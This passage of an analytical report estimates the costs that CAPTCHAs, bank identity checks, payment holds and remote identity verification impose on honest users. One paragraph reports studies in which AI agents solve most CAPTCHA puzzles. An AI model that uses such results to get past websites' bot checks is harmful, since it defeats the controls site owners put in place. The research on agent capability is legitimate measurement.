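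Most people probably take longer than these students, who were young, used the internet every day and were mostly close to the university's servers. The researchers also discarded 28 attempts that took more than a minute. Those attempts lasted at least 1,680 seconds in total, or about 5% of the total time in the remaining data. Some of these users may have stopped to do something else, but others may have found the test hardest.

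### From seconds to 819 million hours

Searles and colleagues used these times to estimate what reCAPTCHA has cost its users worldwide since 2009. They call the calculation informal and note that they have no training in economics.

| | Version 1, distorted text | Version 2, checkbox and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Years in use | 5 | 9 |
| Challenges per day | 100 million | 100 million |
| Total challenges | 183 billion | 329 billion |
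| Seconds per challenge | 9.8 | 3.53 |
| Hours | 497 million | 322 million |
| Value at $7.50 an hour | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion |

These add up to 819 million hours and $6.1 billion. The paper's introduction attributes the whole total to version 2, but about 60% of the hours come from version 1, which Google replaced in 2014. The 9.8-second figure for version 1 also comes from a much older study by other people. On the same assumptions, version 2 takes users about 36 million hours a year, worth roughly $270 million.

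The daily volume is the least reliable number. It comes from a 2010 Google help page, which the researchers cite once for 100 million daily users and once for 100 million solved challenges a day. These quantities differ because one person can solve several challenges. The researchers consider the figure conservative, and it may well be, since reCAPTCHA was on more than 13 million websites by 2023. Google could supply the real number, but its lawyers turned down the researchers' request for data.

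The wage matters less. Using the actual federal minimum of $7.25 instead of $7.50 would lower the total to $5.9 billion, while using Herley's doubled wage would raise it to $11.9 billion.

The researchers also value Google's tracking cookies, the small files that identify a returning browser, at $888 billion. They multiply all 329 billion version 2 sessions by $2.70, the average value of a cookie over its whole lifetime. But a browser can keep the same cookie through hundreds of challenges, so this method counts the same cookie many times. If 100 million people each received one new cookie a year for nine years, the cookies would be worth $2.4 billion at the same price. The $888 billion estimate averages nearly $99 billion a year, more than four times what the researchers say American companies spent on third-party audience data in 2021. Even an accurate figure would measure Google's revenue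 rather than users' losses.

Google announced that from 2 April 2026 it would use reCAPTCHA data only to provide, maintain and secure the service (Sheik, 2026, *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor*). heise's *No more data collection frenzy* links the change to complaints from privacy advocates that the data could end up in Google's advertising profiles. The new terms don't show how much Google earned from the cookies before that date. They also make each website's owner the data controller, the party that decides how to use visitors' personal data.

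### Slower users and people who give up

An earlier study by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), timed 1,400 paid workers recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They took 3.1 to 4.9 seconds on reCAPTCHA's checkbox and 15 to 26 seconds on its pictures. Among other companies' tests, a sliding puzzle took about 29 seconds and a game took up to 42. Times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds more than a 20-year-old.

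If four in five users see only the checkbox, these times give an average of 5.5 to 9.1 seconds per reCAPTCHA. Version 2 would then have taken users between 500 million and 830 million hours, instead of 322 million. The paid workers may have had slower connections, and some may have been multitasking, but they were a broader group than the students at one computing school.

The researchers noticed that many participants in the paid study had started without finishing, so they ran a second study to measure how many people give up. Of the 574 people who began it, 174 (30%) abandoned it. Participants who met the CAPTCHAs while creating mock accounts were more than twice as likely to leave as those told that their task was to solve CAPTCHAs. Nearly half of those who left the account-creation version did so before solving any CAPTCHAs.

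The 30% dropout rate can't be applied directly to a website's customers, because these participants faced ten CAPTCHAs for a small payment and had no use for the accounts. Doubling the pay halved the dropout rate in the account-creation version but raised it by half in the other, which suggests that pay was not the only thing affecting their decisions. The students at Irvine needed their accounts for a course, so they had a much stronger reason to continue. Among people applying for a benefit or opening a bank account, the rate could be well below 30%. But an estimate based only on solving times counts no loss for people who leave at once or for blind users who are shut out by a picture puzzle.

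Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, produced a much larger estimate of the time lost. In *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*, Meunier calculated the total for 4.6 billion internet users each spending 32 seconds on a CAPTCHA every ten days, which comes to 14.7 billion seconds, or about 467 years, every day. The 32 seconds came from Cloudflare's own data, but Meunier gave no evidence for the ten-day interval. Cloudflare also had a product to promote, and used the 500-year figure in the September 2022 press release that launched Turnstile, its replacement for CAPTCHAs (Cloudflare, 2022).

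The table puts the estimates on the same basis, with an hour worth $7.25.

| Task | Seconds | People or tests per day | Hours per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading addresses (Herley, hypothetical) | 60 | 180 million | 1.1 billion | $7.9 billion |
| reCAPTCHA version 2 (Searles and colleagues) | 3.53 | 100 million | 36 million | $0.26 billion |
| All CAPTCHAs (Meunier) | 32 | 460 million | 1.5 billion | $10.8 billion |

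The two CAPTCHA estimates differ by a factor of about 42. Most of the gap comes from the seconds per test, which differ by a factor of nine. By the time of its estimate, Cloudflare had switched from reCAPTCHA to hCaptcha, a rival that took the paid workers 18 to 32 seconds. Cloudflare's estimate also covers every kind of CAPTCHA, but this explains little of the gap, because 97% of the websites with CAPTCHAs used reCAPTCHA in one large survey that the paid study cites. People probably lose between tens of millions and more than a billion hours a year. Even at the high end, the average internet user loses less than 20 minutes a year.

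### When programs pass as often as people

Even a few seconds are a waste if the test doesn't keep programs out. reCAPTCHA had this problem well before the current generation of AI. Searles and colleagues cite researchers whose program got past the checkbox every time in 2016, taking 1.4 seconds, and others who solved 85% of the picture puzzles with a program in 2020. The paid workers solved about 81%. Recent AI therefore explains very little of the 819 million hours. But attackers now have less need for a specialised program, because general-purpose AI agents that can see a screen and use a mouse solve many of these puzzles.

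*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA on simulated web pages. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on average, while the others ranged from 9% to 74%. Agents did worse on cluttered pages and when the test also checked how they had moved and clicked. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models solved one animal-picking puzzle every time and a harder grid puzzle 80–90% of the time. Stronger models have come out since, but a real website may also check a visitor's cookies and past behaviour, so an agent that solves the puzzle may still be blocked.

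Suppose a website receives a million visits, 100,000 of them from programs, and 95% of people pass its test. If only 5% of the programs pass, they fall from 10% of visitors to 0.6% of those who get in. If 90% pass, their share is still 9.5%. Once programs pass as often as people, their share stays at 10%, and the test only turns away 45,000 people and 5,000 programs at random. Making the puzzle harder can then increase the programs' share, if it stops a larger proportion of people than of programs.

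A test that no longer distinguishes people from programs might still make each attempt more expensive, because the attacker has to run a model or pay a solving service. That could deter someone who wants to post a million spam comments, but not an impostor who expects thousands of dollars from one account. Cloudflare (2022) also defended CAPTCHAs as a way to detect attacks, because the share that visitors solve on a given website is usually stable and a sudden change suggests an attack. But a website could get that warning by testing only a small sample of its visitors.

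Some researchers hope new puzzles will restore the gap between what people and programs can solve. Liu and colleagues designed 27 kinds that depend on things like motion, memory and dragging objects accurately. Leading agents solved fewer than one in ten, while people in a small trial solved nearly all of them quickly. The results are encouraging, but programs eventually solved earlier tests based on distorted text, then photographs, then logic puzzles, and each time honest users had to learn a new kind of test.

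Some of the programs that CAPTCHAs block now work for honest users. If a customer asks an AI agent to book a train ticket, a test that stops the agent stops her too. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) reports that more and more web services accept agents as legitimate users, and proposes a test that admits language models but excludes simple scripts. Eight models passed it 96.5% of the time, using an average of 1,647 tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. Honest users would pay a small computing bill instead of giving up their time, but the test would not stop an impostor who also had a language model.

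### What the replacements cost

Cloudflare's first replacement was device attestation, which uses a piece of hardware as evidence that the user is human. The website sends a challenge, the user touches a security key plugged into her computer or held against her phone, and the key signs the challenge with a secret built into it. Cloudflare then checks that the key came from a manufacturer it trusts. Meunier reported that this took five seconds and at most three clicks. Cloudflare's average for a CAPTCHA was 32 seconds, so someone who met one every ten days would save about 16 minutes a year.

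At the minimum wage, those 16 minutes are worth about $2, so a $20 key would take ten years to pay for itself. The comparison is better for people who already have a key or whose phone can do the same job, and worse for anyone whose old phone doesn't qualify. In the initial trial, Cloudflare accepted only certain USB and wireless keys.

Through attestation, Cloudflare also learns who made a user's key and which batch it came from. A batch should contain at least 100,000 keys, which makes it hard to single anyone out, but Meunier acknowledged that some manufacturers' batches were smaller. Cloudflare was working on a cryptographic proof that would hide the manufacturer too. It had also helped develop Privacy Pass, which lets a user solve one challenge and then present tokens to avoid later ones. Tokens especially help people who use privacy tools such as VPNs, because websites challenge them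 more often.

However, a touch on a trusted key doesn't prove that a person touched it. Meunier joked that a drinking-bird toy could press the button, but argued that the toy would still be slower than professional CAPTCHA-solving services. That slowness might be enough to limit spam, though not fraud against a single account.

Cloudflare's next approach required no action from most users. Its software runs short tests in the visitor's browser and shows a puzzle only if the results look doubtful. In April 2022 Cloudflare reported that it was serving 91% fewer CAPTCHAs than a year before, and that the background tests took one second, compared with 32 for a CAPTCHA. About 9% of successful visitors still solved a puzzle. If those puzzles took the usual 32 seconds, the average wait was about four seconds, still far less than 32.

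Cloudflare also found that visitors were 31% less likely to give up than with an ordinary CAPTCHA. This figure covers only visitors "with human properties", as judged by Cloudflare's own software. An honest person with an unusual browser could be mistaken for a program, denied access and left out of the figure. Background checks inspect a visitor's browser and behaviour, so users give up some privacy to save time.

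Google offers a different, optional test that films the user's hand. According to Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification*, the software extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand. Google promises to delete the video after the check, not to link it to the user's identity and never to record sound. Before using a website, the user must still have a camera, be able to make the gesture and be willing to be filmed.

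A passkey replaces a password with a secret key that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. It authenticates a returning user but doesn't show that she is human, or that she gave her real name when she enrolled. The browser will use a passkey only on the website that created it, so a fake bank page gets nothing useful and the user no longer has to spend Herley's minute reading the address. But she has to set up a passkey for each account, and she needs a way to recover the account if she loses her devices. If recovery relies on an emailed code, an impostor can attack that instead. Requiring a new document scan and selfie only postpones the heavier check until she needs to recover the account.

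A more ambitious idea is the personhood credential, which would let a user prove to any website that she was a real person without revealing her name. An issuer, perhaps a government office, would first check once that she was real and hadn't enrolled before. If enrolment took ten minutes and each use saved her a 32-second CAPTCHA, she would recover the time after 19 uses, or about six months at Cloudflare's assumed rate. But someone who couldn't enrol, for example because she had no current identity document, might be locked out of every website that required the credential. People could also sell their credentials or lend them to an AI agent, so a credential would show that a real person had once enrolled, but not who or what was using it now.

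## Money accounts: customer identification and payment fraud controls

A personhood credential would require one thorough identity check per person. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules already require banks to run such a check on every new customer and to monitor the account afterwards. In the United States, a bank collects a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and must verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. Many other countries have similar rules.

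The bank also has to understand roughly what the account is for, keep its records up to date and report suspicious activity to the authorities. A customer who passed every check at the start may therefore get a message years later asking for a new copy of her passport or an explanation of a large deposit. If she misses it, the bank may freeze her account.

Customers pay for some of these controls through higher fees or lower interest on savings, where they can't see the charge. Some also have to wait, or are refused because the address on a bill doesn't match the one on a licence. A bank that has reported a customer to the authorities usually can't tell him, so an honest person can lose an account without learning what he would have to disprove.

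A bank's spending on KYC is hard to separate from its spending on fraud detection, because the same staff and software do both. In Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), payment firms described much of their new spending on scams as an extension of what they already did against fraud and money laundering. Whether KYC is worth its cost is even harder to judge, because a criminal who gives up on opening an account leaves no record.

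### Why banks drop honest customers

De-risking means that a bank drops a whole class of customers instead of judging each one. Remittance firms, which send migrants' wages abroad, are a common example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns £2,000 a year from each small remittance firm's account and spends £1,500 a year checking it. If one such firm in 1,000 causes the bank to be fined £1 million each year, the expected penalty is £1,000 per account, and the bank loses an average of £500 a year on each. It will do better to close all 1,000 accounts, although 999 of the firms have done nothing wrong. Checking the firms more carefully may not save their accounts, because the extra checks also cost money.

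Making banks pay for scams gives them another reason to close accounts. Since October 2024, a British bank whose customer receives money from a scam has usually had to pay half of the victim's refund. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that they had frozen and closed accounts they suspected were being used to pass on stolen money, and had tightened their checks on new customers. One firm had long resisted what it called "blunt restrictions" on particular types of payment, but eventually limited the value of cryptocurrency and international payments.

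Frontier concluded that the risk of honest people losing their accounts was limited, partly because several large firms said their existing controls were adequate. That is weak evidence, since a bank that wrongly closes an account may never discover its mistake. The study gives examples of freezes and closures but doesn't count how many affected honest customers. One consumer organisation described a scam victim who could barely move around and relied heavily on online banking, so a freeze would be much more than an inconvenience for her. Household surveys of people without accounts are a better way to find those missing from banks' records.

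### Which crimes cost more to defend against than they steal

In 2011 a report for the British government estimated that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, a figure that many experts didn't believe. The Ministry of Defence asked a group of researchers for a better estimate. Their reply, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), divided the cost to society into three parts.

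Direct losses are what victims suffer, such as stolen money and time spent resetting passwords. Indirect losses arise because the crime exists, whether or not a particular attack succeeds, as when people avoid online banking. Defence costs are the costs of prevention, including software, police work and inconvenience to honest people. In this scheme, a ten-minute selfie check is a defence cost, while a genuine order that a shop refuses for fear of fraud is an indirect loss.

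Their worldwide estimates, mostly for 2010, allow a comparison for two kinds of payment fraud.

| | Direct losses | Spending on defence | Defence per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online banking fraud | $0.69 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.45 |
| Payment card fraud | $9.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.26 |

The imbalance between defence costs and criminal income was far greater for spam. The network of hijacked computers behind a third of the world's spam earned its owners about $2.7 million in 2010, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam. If the other two thirds earned money at the same rate, defence cost more than 120 times what the spammers earned. For fake antivirus programs and other purely online crimes, indirect and defence costs were at least ten times the criminals' income. Tax and welfare fraud cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year, but defences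 against it cost much less than the fraudsters took.

Anderson and colleagues call the defence costs of card fraud "broadly comparable" with the losses, although they estimate these costs at only about a quarter of the losses, a figure they say is probably too low. They put the indirect losses, the business lost worldwide because consumers or merchants feared fraud, at $30 billion, more than three times the card fraud itself. This number is very rough, because they scaled up British guesses to the whole world.

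None of the defence figures includes the time honest people spend passing checks, even though the framework allows for it. If a billion cardholders each spent a minute a month on security steps, they would lose 200 million hours a year. At $7.25 an hour, that time is worth $1.45 billion, which would raise the cost of defending against card fraud by 60%.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) repeated the exercise. Payment fraud had doubled in seven years but had fallen slightly as a share of the value of payments, according to the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, said the result was "pretty much the same" as before. In round numbers, he put the yearly cost per person at tens of dollars for frauds that had moved online, about ten cents for purely online crime, and about $100 for defence.

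Both studies recommended putting more effort into catching criminals, and the first suggested spending less on prevention. That would suit honest users, who don't have to photograph a driving licence for the police to make an arrest. But both studies came before cheap voice cloning, and the police can do little about a fraudster in a country that won't cooperate.

### Genuine payments refused

The largest of those indirect losses is the $20 billion in business that merchants turn away, mostly through false declines. The way it was estimated shows why published totals for false declines vary so much. The estimate began with a survey by Cybersource, a card-processing company owned by Visa, in which online merchants said they had rejected 4.3% of orders for fear of fraud. Because Cybersource also sold fraud prevention, Anderson and colleagues discounted the figure and assumed that a capable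 firm might refuse valid orders worth 2% of its sales.

British online shopping came to about £50 billion a year at the time. The table applies different definitions to the same sales, and the assumptions in the last two rows are invented.

| What the total includes | Annual total |
|---|---|
| Every refused order, at 4.3% of sales | £2.15 billion |
| Refused orders that were genuine, at 2% of sales | £1 billion |
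| Genuine orders that the customer doesn't then place elsewhere, if half do | £500 million |
| Merchants' lost profit on those orders, at a 20% margin | £100 million |

The top figure is more than 20 times the bottom one, yet any of them could be reported as the cost of false declines. The first row is clearly wrong, because some of the refused orders were fraudulent. Which of the others is right depends on whose loss is being measured. If a customer buys the same shoes from another shop, the customer loses a few minutes, the first shop loses a sale and the second gains one. None of the rows covers the traveller whose card stops working abroad, which may be the worst case for an honest user.

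Merchants also have a good reason to refuse many genuine orders. Suppose a shop sells a coat for $100 that cost it $80. Accepting a fraudulent order loses it $80, and refusing a genuine one loses it $20 of profit. It should therefore refuse any order with more than a 20% chance of being fraudulent. At that threshold, it turns away four honest customers for each thief it stops. A shop selling a $100 download that costs it $5 should accept the order unless the chance of fraud is above 95%. If the card issuer bears the loss, the shop has no financial reason to refuse anyone.

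### Two-factor checks on online payments

European rules try to reduce fraud by having banks make a second check instead of refusing the payment. For most online payments, the bank must ask for two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone), and something she is (such as a fingerprint). Banks can skip this for small payments and those they judge low-risk. When a customer passes the check, card networks generally make the card issuer rather than the shop liable for fraud, so shops have less reason to turn people away.

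The second check makes a stolen card number much less useful, but the rules don't bind merchants outside Europe, and a fraudster can still persuade the customer to approve the payment herself. Chip and PIN, an earlier check for shops that paired a card with a secret number, had similar problems. According to Anderson and colleagues, it created many more terminals from which criminals could steal card details and PINs, and counterfeit fraud grew from 2005 to 2008. As fewer British cash machines accepted copied magnetic stripes, criminals took the fake cards abroad. Overseas fraud on British cards had reached £93.9 million by 2010.

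A second check can also lose merchants a lot of sales. One company told Frontier Economics that after a bank began asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant directly from their bank account, the share who completed such payments fell by about ten percentage points. If 80 in 100 had completed a £50 purchase before, the drop would mean £500 less in payments for every 100 attempts. At the 0.3% fraud rate that Anderson and colleagues give for online card payments, fraud on the original £4,000 would have been about £12.

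The comparison exaggerates the harm, since many of those customers probably paid by card instead, and first payments to a new merchant are riskier than average. It also comes from one company, describing one bank, and that company stood to benefit from fewer checks. Still, few people have a card reader nearby when they shop. Approving payments with a fingerprint on a phone would presumably lose fewer customers, though it excludes anyone without a suitable phone.

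### When the customer sends the money herself

Identity checks don't help against an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into sending him money, for example by posing as her bank. The customer really is the account holder, so her bank has to work out whether she is making a mistake. It asks why she is making the payment, shows her warnings or holds the payment.

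British consumers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims, usually within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 from a refund, and can refuse one to a customer who was too careless, unless a vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself. The rule doesn't cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

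In the same month, British banks gained more time to investigate. Previously they had to make or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day, but they can now take up to 72 hours longer, according to the government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*. FIN.'s *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) sets out the conditions. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by that original deadline, must tell the payer about the delay, and can hold the payment only for as long as it needs to decide. The consumer group Which? supported the power but wanted banks to use it in a careful and targeted way.

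The refund rule seems to have reduced fraud. Frontier Economics found that losses to scams within Britain's main instant payment system were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. Frontier had no banks outside the rule to compare with, so it relied partly on evidence that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. That would fit with the rule giving those firms the strongest incentive to reduce fraud, but firms often do better after an unusually bad year anyway.

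UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the study misses scams that victims are slow to notice, such as romance and investment scams, which its own figures show rising. Frontier acknowledges the gap. If these scams fell as much as the others, the benefit would be £18 million a year larger, but it is too early to know whether they did.

The published refund rates also depend on which losses they count. The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost between October 2024 and March 2026, but this excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Only 301,500 of the roughly 438,300 claims consumers made in that period fell within the rule. Frontier's 65% includes losses that the rule doesn't cover, so it is closer to the chance that a scam victim gets her money back. That chance also depends on her bank. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer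 had been careless, while others never refused a claim for that reason.

### What the delays cost everyone else

Frontier compared the £73 million fall in fraud with the extra £44–56 million a year that the rule cost payment firms, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. Losses to international scams rose by £39 million a year over a similar period. If the rule caused all of that rise by pushing fraud abroad, and slower scams fell as Frontier hopes, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the rule is worthwhile, because scams would probably have grown without it, partly because of AI.

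None of these totals includes the time and trouble of honest customers whose payments were held. The PSR's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* acknowledges that slowing legitimate payments has economic and social costs. But payment firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. One firm said it had asked "tons more questions" and frozen more payments than ever.

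Frontier estimates that there were 34,800 fewer scams a year. If each held payment costs an honest customer £10 in time and worry, 1.7–2.9 million extra holds a year would cancel the whole £17–29 million benefit. That is roughly 50 to 80 holds for each scam prevented. On the most favourable version of the wider estimate, £8 million, only 23 holds per scam prevented would cancel the benefit.

We don't know whether banks delay that many people. Frontier's evidence suggests that they concentrate on riskier payments, and the Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints about delays. Use of the instant payment system grew by 12% in the rule's first year. But £10 would be far too little for a late house deposit or a missed payroll, and payment firms were particularly worried about business customers for this reason. A bank that delays a payment under the new power has to cover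 any resulting interest and late fees, but that wouldn't compensate a buyer who lost the house. One stakeholder said a single purchase could involve between six and 16 screens, and described a customer who was locked out of online banking after spending £13.

Little of this friction is due to AI alone. The rule covers every kind of APP scam, including adverts for goods that don't exist, which don't require a cloned voice. Many firms were already tightening their controls before the rule took effect.

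### How liability changes what banks stop

A bank's share of the losses affects how readily it holds payments, just as it affects how strict an identity check it wants. Suppose a customer wants to send £2,000, and a hold costs the bank £10 in staff time and goodwill but always stops the scam. The bank gains from a hold when

q × s × £2,000 > £10

where q is the chance that the payment is a scam and s is the share of the loss that the bank would have to bear.

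In 2023, banks that had signed a voluntary refund code returned 68% of their customers' losses, compared with 17% at other banks (excluding TSB, which had its own guarantee). Receiving banks generally paid nothing. The table uses those shares and assumes that the new rule covers the whole loss.

| | Share of the loss before | Held if the chance of a scam exceeded | Share now | Holds if the chance of a scam exceeds |
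|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending bank outside the code | 17% | 2.9% | 50% | 1% |
| Sending bank in the code | 68% | 0.7% | 50% | 1% |
| Receiving bank | 0% | Never | 50% | 1% |

A sending bank outside the code was willing to delay about 33 honest customers at the margin for each scam it stopped, and is now willing to delay 99. Banks in the code may have become slightly less strict about outgoing payments, because they can now recover half of each refund. The biggest change is at receiving banks, which had little financial reason to care about incoming scams and now have as much as sending banks do. Frontier also found the clearest new incentive at receiving banks.

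American banks face much weaker pressure to stop these payments. Federal rules usually limit a customer's loss to $50 if she reports a stolen card within two business days, but they don't protect her if she approved the transfer herself (Thoelcke 2026, *Banks Say You Authorized It*). In the formula, s is close to zero, so the victim bears the loss and the bank has little financial reason to delay anyone. Lawsuits could change that. Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that a bank's own fraud alerts may become evidence of what it knew before it released a payment. A bank that fears this could hold every payment its software flags, including the many genuine ones.

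Since December 2024, Singapore has assigned certain phishing losses according to who failed in a duty. The bank pays if it skipped a required precaution, such as a 12-hour wait before a newly activated security token can be used for risky transactions. If the bank met its duties but a phone company failed to filter scam texts, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. A Singaporean bank therefore gains little from holding one more doubtful payment, but every customer with a new token has to wait 12 hours. Some of Frontier's interviewees also wanted phone companies and online platforms to share responsibility in Britain, because many scams start on their services.

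### Two-thirds of firms

PYMNTS reports that "nearly two-thirds of enterprises" lose legitimate customers because identity checks create too much friction. The claim comes from a series of reports it produces with Trulioo, a company that sells identity checks.

The fullest account of the data is in PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Hidden Costs of ‘Good Enough’* (2025), a survey of 350 companies in August and September 2025. In that report, nearly two-thirds of firms (63%) said gaps in their checks limited their ability to expand into new markets or win new customers. 53% reported that people abandoned sign-up because of friction, and 44% said they had wrongly flagged good users. The two-thirds in the later article may come from a different question or from larger firms only, but the article could easily have misreported difficulty expanding as lost customers.

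All of these percentages are shares of firms, so they don't show how many people were affected. A company that loses one customer in 10,000 because of a clumsy selfie check can give the same survey answer as one that loses a third of them. The questions also combine checks on customers with checks on suppliers. PYMNTS does give a rate for large enterprises, which reported wrongly flagging 3.3% of digital transactions, though firms can only estimate this figure.

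The report also says that the 350 firms lose $95 billion a year, or 3.1% of their revenue, to failures in checking identity. That total combines successful fraud, fines and mistakes about honest customers, so it can't show what false alarms cost. The two figures imply that the firms have combined revenue of about $3.1 trillion. Based on the report's size bands, the smaller 78% of firms account for at most $163 billion of that revenue. The other 77 must then average more than $37 billion each, and nearly all of the $95 billion depends on their answers.

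Trulioo supported the research, though PYMNTS says it kept full editorial control. The report recommends "global identity platforms", which Trulioo sells. Among firms that used one, 62.5% said their false declines had fallen over the past year, compared with 58.1% of the others. The percentages fit a split of 128 and 222 firms, and with groups of that size, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 11 points. About 60% of all the firms said false declines were falling, which is hard to reconcile with the article's description of systems that "distrust everyone".

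Later reports add less evidence than they seem to. The May 2026 report presented in PYMNTS's *Why the DIY KYC Model Is Facing a Fraud Reality Check* (2026) reuses the previous summer's survey. According to PYMNTS's *What Happens When the Customer You Rejected Was Real*, 43% of firms that run all their checks in-house complain of too many false positives, against 31% of the whole sample in the original report. Buying checks from a specialist might help, but it might also be that firms with unusual customers, who are hard for any system to check, prefer to do the work themselves.

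The survey shows that many firms believe their checks turn away good customers, and that half say they have encountered AI-generated documents or deepfakes. It doesn't establish how many customers the firms lose, or how many of the checks they added because of AI.

### Attempts to reduce the burden

Of the newer measures, the payee name check, known in Britain as Confirmation of Payee, places the least burden on customers. Before sending a payment, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. If the names match, the customer doesn't have to do anything extra. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025.

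A name check works best when a fraudster sends a false invoice in the name of a real builder, because the account won't be in the builder's name. It helps less when the victim believes she is dealing with a stranger, who can give her the name on the account. Honest payments can also trigger a warning, such as when the customer types a nickname or a shop's trading name. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam and 2% of genuine payments produce a warning. Even if the check catches every scam, customers will see about 200 false warnings for each true one, and many will learn to click through them.

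Frontier's evaluation covered refunds and the publication of fraud data, so the 21% fall it found doesn't show what name checks achieved. The evaluation also offers some evidence that banks can make existing controls less disruptive. One firm said it held more payments after the refund rule began, but now resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. Others expected the same as their software improved. The firms were describing their own progress and gave no figures.

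Reusable digital identity is a more ambitious way to cut the burden of opening an account. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. People would prove who they are once, keep the verified details on their phones and show a bank only the ones it needs. They wouldn't have to photograph their licence for each new account, and the bank wouldn't have to judge whether the photograph was a deepfake. Banks don't have to accept the wallet until about a year later, so it is too early to measure whether it reduces failed or abandoned applications.

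As with a personhood credential, someone who can't enrol in an identity wallet can't use the quick identity check anywhere. Using a wallet is optional, but each bank decides how good the alternative is. Wallets won't shorten payment holds either, because a scam victim can prove her identity and still be tricked into paying.

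## Controlled tests: genuine people turned away by identity checks

Some honest people will fail the identity check required to enrol in a digital wallet. Institutions can't easily count them, but researchers can by recruiting volunteers and confirming their identities, so that every refusal is a false rejection.

### Five products on people's own phones

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's shared sign-in service, Login.gov, arranged a controlled test of five commercial identity verification products on 3,991 people it recruited between August 2023 and April 2024. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

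Participants used their own phones, wherever they happened to be. For each product, in random order, they photographed an identity card and took a selfie. The researchers removed most of the vendors' branding and didn't tell participants whether they had passed. A product could refuse someone because the photograph was poor, the document looked wrong, the faces didn't match or the liveness check failed. All of these counted as false rejections, so the rates cover the whole process.

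The vendors are anonymous. The table's third column gives the range within which the researchers treated differences between groups of people as possibly due to chance.

| Product | False rejection rate | Range allowed for each group | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (refused less) |
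| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black, and darkest skin tones (refused more) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

(The paper prints Hedgehog's upper limit as 63.1%, apparently by swapping two digits.)

Even the best product refused more than one genuine person in ten. The break-even base rate also depends heavily on the choice of product. Replacing Marmot's refusal rate for genuine people with Hedgehog's in the cost formula raises it from 0.29% to about 1.2%, if both products catch the same share of impostors.

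A real service would usually let people try again, but this helps less when the cause of the failure persists, as with a worn licence. If each attempt had an independent 10.5% chance of failing, only about 1.1% of people would fail twice. If instead half of the people Marmot refused had a document it could never read, more than 5% of honest users would fail no matter how many times they tried.

The results may also understate how often the products refuse genuine users, because they leave out everyone who gave up before finishing all five. Fatima and colleagues suspect that these people were less comfortable with the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people dropped out and Marmot would have refused 40% of them. Including them would raise its refusal rate from 10.5% to about 13.2%.

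The biggest gap in the results is that they don't show how well the products caught fraud. The researchers submitted some known fraudulent attempts to make sure that vendors hadn't simply set their products to let everyone in, but left those attempts out of the results. Marmot may therefore have refused fewer honest people because it was more accurate or because it was more lenient. Hedgehog may have been very strict or simply inaccurate.

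In Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot*, Jay Meier of FaceTec, which sells face verification, complains that the GSA tested companies that assemble identity services, often from other firms' components, instead of the firms that make the face-matching software. That would be a serious flaw in a test of the software itself, but it matters much less here because applicants have to get through the assembled service.

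In response, the GSA told Nextgov/FCW that Login.gov's vendor used one of the highest-performing algorithms in NIST's tests (*GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech*, 2024). Those tests cover how well algorithms compare faces, so a good result doesn't show how many people Login.gov turns away over a blurred photograph of a licence.

### How large a difference between groups the test could detect

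Fatima and colleagues compared 13 groups: five by race or ethnicity, two by gender, three by age and three by skin tone. With so many comparisons, one group will often look different by chance. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%.

To deal with this, the researchers calculated a single margin for each product. They drew a new sample at random from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and measured how far each group's rejection rate moved from its original value. They recorded only the largest change in any group. They did this 1,000 times and set the margin at a level that about one sample in 40 exceeded. They called a product inequitable if any group's rate differed from the product's overall rate by more than this margin.

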